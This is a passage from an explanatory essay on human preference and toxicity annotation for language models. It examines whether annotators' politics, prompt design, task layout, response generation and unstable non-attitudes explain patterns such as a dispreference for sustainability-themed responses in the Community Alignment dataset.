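Even when groups differ reliably, an annotator's group may be a weak predictor of their label. Suppose 60 of 100 left-leaning annotators and 40 of 100 right-leaning annotators call a post toxic. The 20-point gap is statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.005. But if someone guessed that all the left-leaning annotators and none of the right-leaning ones had called the post toxic, they would misjudge 80 of the 200, compared with roughly 100 if they had tossed a coin for each. Treating a fact about a group's average as a fact about its members is called the ecological fallacy.

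Political labels could be even less useful for predicting choices about sustainability. If the changes in win rate were −28 points on the left and −43 on the right, as in the earlier example, left-leaning annotators would choose the response that emphasises sustainability 36% of the time and right-leaning annotators 28.5% of the time. Both groups would usually choose the other response, so that would be the best guess for any annotator, whatever their politics.

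Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether group membership helps to predict toxicity labels, using about 112,000 labels by 5,002 people. Their basic model had a separate component for each annotator, trained on that person's labels. They then added components shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people between groups at random. Adding either real or random groups hardly changed performance. For women, the score was 62.2 out of 100 for the basic model, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones. No difference between the models was significant for any group.

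This was a demanding test because the basic model had already learned from each person's own labels. If an annotator's labels are already known to be strict about insults, knowing their age may add nothing, even if older people are stricter on average. The test also left out annotators' politics, although the dataset records it. Orlikowski and colleagues expect group information to be more useful when the texts are about those groups.

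A sequel, *Beyond Demographics* (2025), addressed the first limitation by predicting the labels of annotators who were not in the training data. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues trained a language model on 147,000 ratings by 2,614 Americans, who had judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. For annotators in the training data, adding age, gender, race and education improved the predictions, but adding an identification number for each annotator improved them much more. For new annotators, demographics made almost no difference.

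The model improved because it used demographics to recognise individuals. The improvement was largest for people whose combination of traits was unique in the data, such as a single Pacific Islander man in his late forties without a college degree. Orlikowski and colleagues found no consistent improvement for common combinations, where the model would have needed to learn something about the group. The traits again did not include politics.

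There is also evidence that demographics can help if a model has the right structure. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that chooses between specialised sub-networks, partly based on the annotator's demographics. On the large toxicity dataset, it predicted individual ratings more accurately than the other models tested in every demographic group. It also did well on offensiveness and on conversations between doctors and patients, but worse on a safety dataset in which demographics predicted little.

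This result is hard to credit to demographics alone, because the model also learns a representation of each annotator. One competitor received the same kinds of information and did much worse on toxicity, so the model's structure mattered too. But only 40% of the annotators in the toxicity test had appeared in the training data, so group information could help more. The study and the null results together suggest that group patterns exist in some datasets but are weak enough for many models to miss.

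Left-leaning and right-leaning annotators can differ on average even when politics is a poor predictor of individual labels. In the example of 200 people, politics accounts for only 4% of the variance in the label, yet replacing the left-leaning annotators with right-leaning ones would turn a 60% majority for "toxic" into a 60% majority against. For the political explanation of a dispreference, group averages matter more than individual choices.

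### From rating posts to choosing an answer

A choice between two responses removes one of the ways in which politics can affect a rating. If an annotator judges response A and response B by the model above, the difference between the two scores, apart from noise, is

$$y_{aA} - y_{aB} = (v_A - v_B) + \gamma(z_A - z_B) + \delta x_a (z_A - z_B)$$

The annotator's baseline and the general effect of politics, β, cancel out because they shift both scores equally. A conservative who finds everything more offensive than a liberal does, by the same amount, would still make the same choices. Only δ remains, the effect of politics on how people react to particular content. So although annotator traits had no effect on their own in the offensiveness and hate speech data, this doesn't rule out an effect of politics in preference data. The relevant evidence is the effects of combinations of traits and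 content, which were few and varied from one dataset to another.

Preference labels meet one of the two conditions that seem to make annotators' politics matter. "Which response do you prefer?" is about as loosely defined as a label can be, so annotators can apply political criteria unless they are instructed not to.

The other condition, a charged subject, is mostly missing from requests for an outfit or a website. A response can introduce such a subject, but the annotator will also judge the response on other things. Someone planning a weekend in Lisbon also cares about price, location and readability, while someone rating a post for racism has been asked about little else. Political differences should therefore usually be smaller in preference data than in ratings of racist posts.

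The estimates for sustainability fit this expectation. The change in win rate differs by 10 to 18 points between left-leaning and right-leaning annotators, which corresponds to a V of about 0.05 to 0.10 for individual choices. This is close to the V of 0.06 for ideology and conspiracy labels. A V of 0.27, the value for speculation, would require a difference of about 50 points.

If politics affects choices mainly when the subject is politically charged, left-wing and right-wing annotators should differ more on the prompts they wrote themselves than on the prepared ones, which avoided politics. A fair test would have to compare the two groups on prompts about similar subjects.

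## How response generation, prompts and instructions shape preferences

Studies of toxic content compare annotators with different politics on the same texts. The reverse comparison holds annotators' values constant and changes how researchers collect the data. If a pattern then appears or disappears, the annotators' politics can't be the reason. Nobody has run this comparison in full on preference data from real people, but experiments with simulated annotators, rewritten responses and randomly assigned task layouts each cover part of it.

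### One instruction, two kinds of difference

PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction but contain different kinds of features. The PRISM features that Movva and colleagues found mostly concern how a response engages with a question. Responses that address a prompt about abortion with substantive information gain 11 percentage points, those that assert definite opinions lose 8, and those that decline to give an opinion on a controversial subject lose 14. In Community Alignment, the responses differ in what they recommend, such as luxury or budget options, or famous or lesser-known sights.

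Differences in annotators' choices can't have produced this contrast, because the method finds the features before it uses the labels, but their prompts could have influenced it. PRISM encouraged people to raise contentious subjects, on which models often hedge or refuse, while Community Alignment's annotators began with prepared prompts that avoided politics. The two projects also recruited annotators in different countries and through different companies, and the median annotator held 6 conversations in PRISM and 26 in Community Alignment. Movva and colleagues think how the responses were generated probably explains the contrast, but the comparison alone can't establish this.

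The same difficulty affects a broader comparison in their paper. A language model marked 12 general features in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets, and several features that helped a response in one dataset hurt it in another. Flippant jokes help on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF. A critical stance helps on Reddit but hurts in Community Alignment. These reversals don't require people with different values, since the same person might enjoy a joke on Reddit and dislike it from an assistant. But the people do differ between datasets, as do the prompts and responses.

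### A simulated annotator with fixed values

Zhang and colleagues removed most of these differences in an experiment. They first measured how often different values appear among the responses an annotator could choose from. Developers usually generate candidate responses by temperature sampling, in which a model picks each next word at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely words. The model generates each response independently of the others.

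For everyday prompts, Zhang and colleagues counted how often a set of four responses included at least one that expressed a given value. Traditional values, such as religion, family and respect for authority, appeared in 15% of the sets on average across 21 models. Survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, appeared in 30%. When the researchers told a model to write four responses together that represent diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%, although the instruction named neither kind of value. Raising the temperature made the models' wording more random but did not reliably make their values more varied.

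The researchers then tested whether a model could learn a value from each kind of data. They made three datasets from PRISM's opening prompts. One had responses that a single Llama model wrote independently, one had PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and one had responses that the same Llama model wrote together. In every dataset, GPT-4o played the annotator and chose the response that best expressed an assigned value. The researchers trained models on these choices and had GPT-4o compare their answers with those of the untrained versions. A win rate of 50% means training didn't move the model towards the value.

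The responses written together gave the highest win rate in 31 of the experiment's 32 combinations of value, training method and model size. A small Llama model trained towards traditional values by direct preference optimisation had a win rate of 49% with the independent responses, 56% with the responses from 21 models, and 81% with the responses written together. For self-expression values, which include personal autonomy and environmental protection, the win rates were 68%, 63% and 96%.

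The simulated annotator had the same preferences in all three datasets. A committed traditionalist's preferences would therefore barely show in the first dataset, and a researcher who analysed it might wrongly conclude that the annotator was indifferent to tradition.

The experiment provides weaker evidence on whether sampling can create a misleading pattern. GPT-4o's instructions concerned only values, so it could choose a response about family duty even if the user had asked how to build a website. Real annotators also care whether the response answers the question. The results show that responses written together differ more in their values, but not that they are equally good answers. Writing responses together makes annotators' values measurable, but it may also produce irrelevant content that annotators reject.

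### The plain answer in the five-country survey

The survey of 15,000 people by Zhang and colleagues shows how often people choose a plain answer when value-laden ones are also available. The researchers recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries and showed each person 20 of 60 everyday prompts. Every prompt came with a plain answer, a balanced answer and two answers from opposite ends of a value dimension, such as traditional versus secular. Americans chose the plain answer 61% of the time and Indians 35%.

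Poor alternatives don't obviously explain why the plain answer was popular. The researchers picked sets in which the answers seemed equally plausible and asked the model for two or three sentences each time, so the answers should have differed less in relevance and length than those in Community Alignment. Many people seem to prefer an answer that doesn't emphasize a value, even when the alternatives are reasonable. But the plain answer may also have been better in ways nobody measured, because the model didn't have to express a particular value when writing it.

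The gap between the United States and India suggests that this taste isn't universal. Half of the Indian participants read the texts in Hindi, but professional translators had translated them from the same English texts, so the model's weaker Hindi can't explain the gap. Indians may be more receptive to answers that express values, or less attracted to the style of the plain answer. In either case, a pool with more Americans would show a larger loss for value-laden responses, whatever the annotators' politics.

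The plain answer also changed which values people appeared to hold. On each dimension, Zhang and colleagues scored a choice 1 if it was secular or favoured self-expression, 0.5 if it was balanced, and 0 if it was traditional or favoured survival, then averaged each person's scores. The averages centred on the balanced position in every country when the researchers excluded choices of the plain answer. Including those choices shifted the averages towards self-expression, because the researchers generally classed the plain answer that way.

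Someone who chose the plain answer for its clarity would therefore have seemed to support values that include environmental protection. In Community Alignment, choosing a plain answer over one about sustainability instead makes the annotator seem hostile to environmentalism. The same taste for plain answers can make people seem either for or against environmental values, depending on the other answers offered.

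### Rewriting a single feature

Responses that mention sustainability in a finished dataset may also differ in price, tone or layout from the responses they are compared with. Counterfactual rewriting can isolate the effect of mentioning sustainability. A language model rewrites a response to add or remove only that mention, and people or a reward model then judge the two versions.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed a version of this method for reward models. The quantity they want to estimate is the average treatment effect:

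$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x, Y(1)) - R(x, Y(0))\right]$$

*R* is the reward model's score for a response to prompt *x*. *Y*(1) is a response with the feature, *Y*(0) is the same response without it, and 𝔼 is the average over prompts and responses. Simply comparing the average scores of responses that happen to have the feature with those that don't can mislead. For example, if negative film reviews also contain more typing errors than positive ones, this comparison would attribute the effect of the errors to the negativity.

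Rewriting has a similar weakness. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change only the sentiment of a text, it nearly always corrected the typing errors too. A comparison of the original with the rewrite would measure both changes. Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. For a response *y* that has the feature, the first rewrite removes it and the second restores it. The comparison is then between the two rewrites:

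$$\delta = R\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x, \text{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

Here Re(*y*, 0) is the rewrite without the feature, and the outer Re(…, 1) adds the feature back. The rewriter has corrected typing errors in both texts, so the corrections cancel out.

Reber and colleagues prove that this gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature. Those changes also must not strengthen or weaken the feature's own effect on the score.

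For sustainability, the first assumption could easily fail. In the Lisbon example, response B recommends a hotel with an environmental certificate to somebody who wants a cheap weekend. A model told to remove the sustainability content might substitute an ordinary hotel at the same price, which would change only sustainability, or a hostel, which would also change whether the response respects the budget. If the rewriter tends to add practical details when it removes sustainability and drop them when it puts sustainability back, the second rewrite repeats the problem instead of cancelling it. The instruction would have to specify what must stay the same, such as the price level and the number of recommendations, and somebody would have to check that these did stay the same.

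The result also depends on which responses the researcher starts from. Removing sustainability from a response that is mostly about it might greatly improve the response, while adding a remark about local ingredients to a good restaurant recommendation might make no difference. Reber and colleagues estimate these two effects separately and warn that there is no reason to expect them to match. The 34-point loss in Community Alignment comes from the responses that Llama happened to write, so it doesn't reliably predict how annotators would react to a brief, relevant mention of sustainability.

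### Length, lists and jargon

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared people's judgments with models' in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They used double rewriting to make pairs of responses that differed mainly in one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers used the majority judgment. Four reward models and three general-purpose language models judged pairs made in the same way.

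Averaged over the five features, the models' preference conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Some of the conflict must be noise, because a majority of three people is not very reliable. If each person had a 70% chance of choosing the response that most people prefer, the majority would choose it 78% of the time, and a model that always chose it would still conflict with the majority in 22% of cases. But noise in the human judgments doesn't explain why the models tended to prefer responses with more of these features. On average, the correlation between having more of the feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

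Human choices also looked different once Bharadwaj and colleagues had isolated a feature. In 2,500 pairs from the data used to train the reward models, when only one response was structured as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. In the pairs rewritten to isolate a feature, the association with preference was considerably stronger for lists and weaker for jargon. People apparently like lists for their own sake, while jargon's small advantage in ordinary data may come from something that accompanies it, such as expertise. However, the two sets of judgments came from different people and prompts, and isolating a feature may make it more noticeable.

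A pattern in ordinary data can therefore overstate or understate the effect of the feature itself. None of the five features concerns a topic or a political value, so the study doesn't show whether ordinary data overstates or understates the sustainability effect.

Community Alignment's figures do put a limit on how much list formatting could contribute. A response in paragraphs loses 48 points to one with a list. If sustainability responses are more often the ones in paragraphs, they inherit part of that loss. Let *d* be the share of sustainability pairs in which only the sustainability response is in paragraphs, minus the share in which only the other response is. The inherited loss is then about

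$$48 \times d$$

If the difference were 20 percentage points, formatting would account for about 10 of the 34 points. It would account for all 34 only if the difference were 71 percentage points, which is hard to believe when one model wrote all the responses. Formatting could therefore inflate the sustainability effect, but it is very unlikely to be the main cause.

Movva and colleagues hold word count constant, so a paragraph about the climate in one response takes the place of something else. The 34 points therefore measure the effect of replacing other content with sustainability content. Adding a paragraph to the end of a complete answer might have a much smaller effect, or none. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test of length, the longer versions repeat the same information in more words, whereas longer answers in ordinary data often contain more information as well.

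### Prompts that make a feature relevant

Whether a feature improves a response can depend entirely on the prompt. Reber and colleagues note that a recipe may be helpful in answer to a question about cooking but not to one about history. A regression that estimates a single effect for sustainability averages over prompts where it is relevant and prompts where it isn't.

Giving each prompt its own baseline doesn't solve this. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) used such baselines to study which of 19 features raise a reward model's scores on HH-RLHF. After training on the dataset, the model scored harmless texts 2.09 points higher than harmful ones, while an earlier version had scored them 0.85 points lower. The baselines remove any effect of the prompt that is common to both responses' scores, but the analysis still assumes that each feature has the same effect whatever the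 user asked.

To test for relevance, the effect itself has to vary with the prompt:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\big(\alpha + (\beta + \theta q) z + \gamma \ell\big)$$

Here *q* is 1 if the prompt raises the subject and 0 if it doesn't. *z* is again the feature's value, and ℓ is the difference in length. The feature's effect is β for unrelated prompts and β + θ for related ones. If the relevance confound explains the sustainability result, β should be strongly negative and β + θ should be close to zero or positive.

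Movva and colleagues tested more broadly whether information about the prompt helps to predict choices. It helped noticeably on HH-RLHF but little on average, raising the score only from 0.717 to 0.726. But an average over all pairs is a poor test of one feature. If one in twenty of the sustainability pairs in Community Alignment had a prompt about the environment, they would make up 0.65% of the dataset. Even if annotators reversed their preference in these pairs, so that sustainability responses won 67% of them, taking this into account would raise overall prediction accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points.

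Sorting the sustainability pairs by prompt, as suggested earlier, would be a much more sensitive test. Even if each comparison supplied only one pair, the roughly 71,000 English comparisons in the earlier release would include about 9,000 with a sustainability difference. One in twenty of these is about 460, enough to estimate the change in win rate to within about 9 points. The margin would be wider after accounting for annotators who made several choices, but a loss of 34 points would still be easy to distinguish from no loss.

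The mix of prompts could determine whether the overall result is positive or negative. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that annotators favour sustainability by 20 points when the prompt is about the environment and disfavour it by 40 points otherwise. If a tenth of the sustainability pairs have environmental prompts, annotators disfavour sustainability by 34 points overall. If more than two thirds do, annotators with the same preferences appear to favour it.

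Sorting prompts by whether they mention the environment would miss some where it is relevant, such as a question about which car to buy, where fuel consumption matters. It would be better to have raters judge how well each response addresses the request, without knowing which response won. A smaller loss on environmental prompts could also reflect who wrote those prompts. Comparing the same annotator's choices on both kinds of prompt would largely avoid this problem.

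### Layouts and instructions

The design of the labelling task can also change the results. The clearest evidence comes from a hate speech experiment in *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), which randomly assigned 917 American crowd workers to five versions of a task. The groups labelled the same 3,000 tweets with the same definitions, and three workers in each group judged each tweet. Only the arrangement of the questions differed. The table gives the percentage of labels that marked a tweet as hate speech or as offensive.

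| Arrangement of the task | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8 | 51.6 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2 | 58.5 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5 | 54.4 |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8 | 59.0 |

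Workers were randomly assigned to groups, so the groups should have had nearly the same politics. Yet the arrangement of the questions changed the share of hate speech labels by up to 6.7 percentage points and the share of offensive language labels by up to 7.4. Effort may be part of the reason. Workers marked the fewest tweets when both questions were on one screen. They also marked fewer tweets as offensive when that question came in a second round, which Kern and colleagues suggest may be due to fatigue.

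These effects are similar in size to the political difference over sustainability. Left-leaning annotators choose the sustainability response about 5 to 9 percentage points more often than right-leaning ones, which corresponds to a gap of 10 to 18 points in the change in win rate. But the effects may not carry over to preference data. If a layout makes people more likely to apply a label, that effect would cancel out when they choose between two responses, just as an annotator's general strictness does. A layout would affect preferences only if it changed how much weight people give to particular features.

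In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), seven language models labelled the same 3,000 tweets three times under each of 12 task designs, which varied, among other things, in whether they also asked for a confidence score. As the title indicates, the labels were reliable but varied with the design. An annotator who gives the same answer twice may therefore be responding to the same artefact of the task design both times.

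Instructions can influence what annotators pay attention to. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) tested an extra step meant to draw on people's lived experience when they judged potentially harmful content. The 60 people who took this step gave an average harm rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 for the 44 who did not, and their labels for the same item varied more. The step raised ratings by 0.28 among people with relevant lived experience and by 0.40 among people without it. In this small sample, the step affected ratings more than lived experience did, since the two groups differed by 0.20 without the step and 0.08 with it.

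Community Alignment's instructions may have strengthened the role of politics by telling annotators to judge by their own values, but may also have weakened it by asking some of them to justify their choices. Zhang and colleagues required a written reason for 28% of the annotations in the main phase and removed people who repeatedly gave poor reasons. Writing "It answers my question" is easier than explaining a feeling about environmentalism, so the requirement may have favoured practical responses. A simple test would be to compare the sustainability effect in choices with and without a required reason, provided that the reasons were requested at random.

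### Order on the screen and in the sequence

What annotators have just read can affect their next judgment. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), which had people rate how subjective texts are, an annotator reported giving lower scores after several highly subjective texts in a row. This is one person's impression, but the paper cites similar effects in ratings of emotion, product reviews and hate speech. In preference data, a third themed response in a row might annoy an annotator more than the first. If so, the loss for sustainability should grow during a session.

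The order of the responses within a comparison seems to matter less. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset from Nvidia, favoured the second response by 5.1 percentage points. This could be because people remember the last thing they read, or because stronger models happened to write more of the second responses. *PARIKSHA* (2024) isolated the effect of order by repeating 10% of its comparisons with the two responses swapped. People's choices were over 90% consistent on average, so order had little influence on most of them.

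Community Alignment's plain response was the fourth of four in the first turn, so its position could still have given it a small advantage. If annotators also saw it last, a preference for the last response would have made every theme look less preferred. Movva and colleagues shuffled the responses before their analysis, but that can't remove any effect the original order had on annotators' choices. An advantage of about 5 points in the first turn would explain only a small part of a 34-point loss.

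## Whether labels record stable preferences at all

The position of a response on the screen matters most when an annotator has no firm view of the responses. Someone who wants a cheap hostel will choose the response that recommends one wherever it appears, but someone without an opinion has to choose on some other basis, such as position. If many labels come from people without a settled view, their rejection of a response may reflect neither their politics nor how a model wrote the responses.

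### Answers without a settled view

Ghafouri and colleagues base their argument on older research into surveys and decisions. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to answer without having an opinion, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Converse called such answers non-attitudes. An annotator choosing between two equally polite replies to "Hello" may also have no preference, but the dataset still records one reply as preferred.

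In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic described constructed preferences, which people form only when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. In the Lisbon example, an annotator who thinks first of the budget picks the hostels. After reading about a heatwave, the same annotator might notice the train journey and pick the other response. Both choices rest on real concerns, but neither shows how the annotator usually weighs them.

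A third problem, measurement non-invariance, arises when a question means different things to different groups. Suppose annotators must choose the more helpful of two responses to a user who has lost their job. One lists the benefits the user can claim, and the other offers sympathy. Annotators who take "helpful" to mean practical will pick the first, and those who take it to mean supportive will pick the second, even if they all agree about what an unemployed person needs.

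Non-attitudes would make the sustainability result harder to explain. If a third of the choices were random, the average change in win rate among the rest would have to be −51 points to produce the overall −34. Constructed preferences could produce the result if most annotators noticed the same thing first, such as an opening sentence about the climate in a reply about evening wear.

### Asking the same thing twice

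Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks on whether a label reflects a stable preference:

- Temporal consistency: does the annotator judge the same item the same way at another time?
- Framing consistency: does the judgment survive a change of wording that keeps the meaning?
- Order consistency: does it survive swapping the two responses?
- Cross-item consistency: does the annotator take similar positions on different items that involve the same value?

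A single label per pair can't show whether a preference is weak or firm, so repeated labels are needed. Annotators reject the response that emphasises sustainability about 67% of the time. If each annotator had a 67% chance of rejecting it on every viewing, they would repeat their earlier choice 56% of the time (0.67² + 0.33²). If they all had fixed opinions that differed from pair to pair, they would repeat it every time, and the overall rate could still be 67%. Annotators were over 90% consistent in PARIKSHA's swapped comparisons, which suggests that many such choices are fairly stable.

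Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM and in the newer *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for which 100 Americans rated how harmful it would be for an AI to answer each of 150 prompts, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used text embeddings to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 20% of pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) and 36% in *PluriHarms* (240 of 673) were inconsistent.

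These figures overstate how often people contradicted themselves. In 71 of the 136 PRISM cases, the responses weren't identical, so the participant may have liked one more than the other. The paper also gives a rate of 55% for PRISM, based on 43,933 pairs. A set that large probably includes different models' answers to the same message, which ought to receive different scores. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 observations come from prompts that the researchers judged to differ in harmfulness.

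The three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that they judged equivalent are better evidence. On these, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. The average rating was 15 points lower for the second wording, so the change moved many people in the same direction. But some may have seen a real difference between the requests. On a harmless pair about executives at Goldman Sachs, only 5% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

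In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent cases involved exactly the same prompt, response and model. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these into four categories. They use "measurement artefact" narrowly, to mean that the annotator misread or misunderstood the task.

| Category | Example from PRISM | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | One person scored a standard reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
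| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the way of asking |
| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeated the user's question got 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing with a statement about insurrection got 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training, allowing for differences between people |

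The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the cases, but the researchers selected only inconsistent ratings, so this isn't the share of non-attitudes in PRISM as a whole. They also inferred people's states of mind largely from the content. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes because they could think of no reason for the differing scores. But PRISM participants saw competing responses, so a plain greeting might have scored higher beside a bad reply than beside a warmer one.

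In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how attached people are to their choices. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After four of these comparisons, Wu showed them the response they had rejected, described it as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants failed to object in 91% of the 200 trials. One had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

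This result shows that people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, so the written reasons in Community Alignment are weaker evidence of why a response lost than they appear. It doesn't show that the original choices were random, because participants could no longer see both responses, and some gave reasons that matched their real choice without mentioning the swap.

### What a consistency filter removes

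Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority harm label for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts and moves mean ratings by 13.2 points. Their appendix supports smaller effects.

For this analysis, they used a different measure of inconsistency. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much an annotator's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts:

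$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of annotator } a\text{'s ratings in theme } t}{\text{expected variance in random sets of the same size}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference to how widely the annotator's ratings vary. When the annotators were split at the median, the more consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

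The majority labels came from repeated draws of five annotators per prompt, and a prompt counted as harmful if most of the five rated it above the midpoint. Drawing only from the consistent half of annotators reversed 17 labels compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the inconsistent half reversed 11. The 18.6% figure appears to be the sum of the two, 28 of 150. Removing inconsistent annotators therefore reverses about 11% of the labels. Some of these reversals might also occur with a random half of the annotators, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

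The inconsistency ratio may penalise careful judgment. Li and colleagues wrote prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so an annotator who rates five prompts about self-harm at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 may be tracking their severity, while one who rates them all above 90 may be reacting to the topic. If both annotators' ratings vary equally across the full set of prompts, the first gets a much higher ratio.

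A filter based on this ratio would therefore tend to remove people with lenient views of harm, whether or not their ratings are noisy. They could also differ politically from the people who remain. Li and colleagues found that liberal annotators gave lower harm ratings than conservatives, although demographic and psychological traits together explained only 2.3% of the variance.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether politics predicted the inconsistency ratio. In a model that covered 97 annotators and included their other traits, the coefficient for politics was −0.015, with a standard error of 0.012, which isn't significantly different from zero. They therefore found no evidence that inconsistency is more common on one side, though a sample this small could miss a modest difference. They don't report how the reversed labels differ between liberals and conservatives.

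A similar filter could be especially misleading for the sustainability effect. An annotator who likes environmental advice about cars but rejects it in replies about formal wear would seem less consistent than one who always rejects it. Removing the first annotator would discard evidence that relevance matters and make the dislike look more general than it is. Filtering on repeated, identical pairs would avoid this.

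### Different readings that look political

Consistency checks can miss measurement non-invariance, which here means that groups of annotators interpret the same question differently. For example, right-leaning annotators might take "Which response do you prefer?" to mean "Which one answers the question better?", while left-leaning annotators take it to mean "Which advice do you approve of more?" Each person could give the same answer every time, and right-leaning annotators would still reject responses that promote sustainability more often than left-leaning annotators would. A test of whether the effect of sustainability differs between the groups would then find a political gap, even if both groups had the same views about the environment and about what makes a good answer.

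The more abstract a label is, the more room it leaves for judgments that don't reflect a stable preference. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) collected 98 definitions of hate speech from academic papers, laws and online platforms.

Differential item functioning analysis, a method from educational testing, checks whether people from different groups respond differently to a question even when they have the same level of whatever the test measures. If pupils of equal mathematical ability do better or worse on one question depending on where they grew up, the question may test something other than mathematics, such as knowledge of the rules of cricket.

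Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, applied a version of this method to annotators. They used a collection of 50,000 social media comments that 10,000 people had rated on ten aspects of hate speech, such as insult and violence. The chance of a rating of *k*, relative to the next lower rating, is

$$\log \frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k + \mu$$

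where θ is the comment's hatefulness, δ is how extreme the aspect is, α is the annotator's general reluctance to give high ratings, and τ accounts for how rarely people use a rating. The last term, μ, is an adjustment for a particular combination of annotator group and target group. If it isn't zero, that group treats comments about that target differently, even when the comments are equally hateful overall.

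Sachdeva and colleagues also estimated each annotator's reluctance to see hatefulness separately for comments about Black and White people. The difference between the two estimates varied strongly with political ideology (p = 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵). Compared with conservatives, liberals more readily saw hatefulness in comments about Black people than in comments about White people.

Liberals and conservatives may have understood the questions differently or held different values, and either could produce this result. Comparing their answers across questions can help tell these explanations apart. If the groups agreed on how insulting and violent a comment was but disagreed on whether it was hate speech, they probably understood the term "hate speech" differently. If they disagreed on most of the questions, a difference in values would be more plausible.

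Community Alignment records only one overall choice per comparison, so researchers can't do the same with its labels. For that, annotators would also have to say, for example, which response is more practical and which fits the request better. The estimated gap of 10 to 18 points between left and right could therefore include some difference in how people read the question.

### The annotator's temporary state

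An annotator's judgment may also depend on how they feel that day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that people who work under sustained stress may come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation. Fatigue could also shift preferences, for example toward short, direct answers.

The researchers who proposed that annotators' stress causes a particular style in models' answers have not tested this hypothesis. The evidence that annotation work causes psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, where people review violent or abusive material, rather than from comparing chatbot responses. The researchers' planned pilot study would check whether they can reliably measure the expected style in models' answers. Even a positive result wouldn't show that stress had caused it.

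Their argument that such an effect could survive in a large dataset is sound, though. If a fraction *f* of labels comes from people in the altered state, and that state changes the chance of choosing a response by δ, the overall chance changes by *f* × δ. If a fifth of the labels are affected and δ is 15 percentage points, the overall change is 3 points. A shift that most annotators share doesn't cancel out over many labels the way individual good and bad days do.

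At most, fatigue might explain a small part of the sustainability effect. The sustainability response wins 33% of the time, which is 17 percentage points below an even split. Even if half of the labels came from tired people, fatigue would have to lower their chance of choosing it by 34 percentage points to produce that gap.

### When a noisy choice is still useful

Defenders of standard methods can reply that a preference doesn't have to be perfectly stable to be worth learning. If an annotator chooses response A in 75% of contexts, they have a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry model can represent as a score gap of about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reply when the variation comes from legitimate considerations, such as when price matters more on one occasion and comfort on another.

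Averaging labels works well when annotators lean the same way and choose independently. If each has a 75% chance of picking A, a majority of five will favour A about 90% of the time, and a majority of 25 more than 99% of the time. If annotators have non-attitudes, meaning no real preference to measure, extra labels only bring the result closer to a tie. If their choices follow a shared cue unrelated to quality, such as screen position, extra labels make the wrong answer look more certain.

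Wu reversed some of the labels in HH-RLHF to test how much random error reward models can tolerate. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses in a small model, and a larger model required 33%. With 30% reversed, the small model still ranked more than 61% of pairs correctly. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps did far more damage than reversing the 30% with the largest. This comparison probably exaggerates the harm from real uncertainty, because an unsure annotator would choose each response about half the time, while Wu reversed every label in the group.

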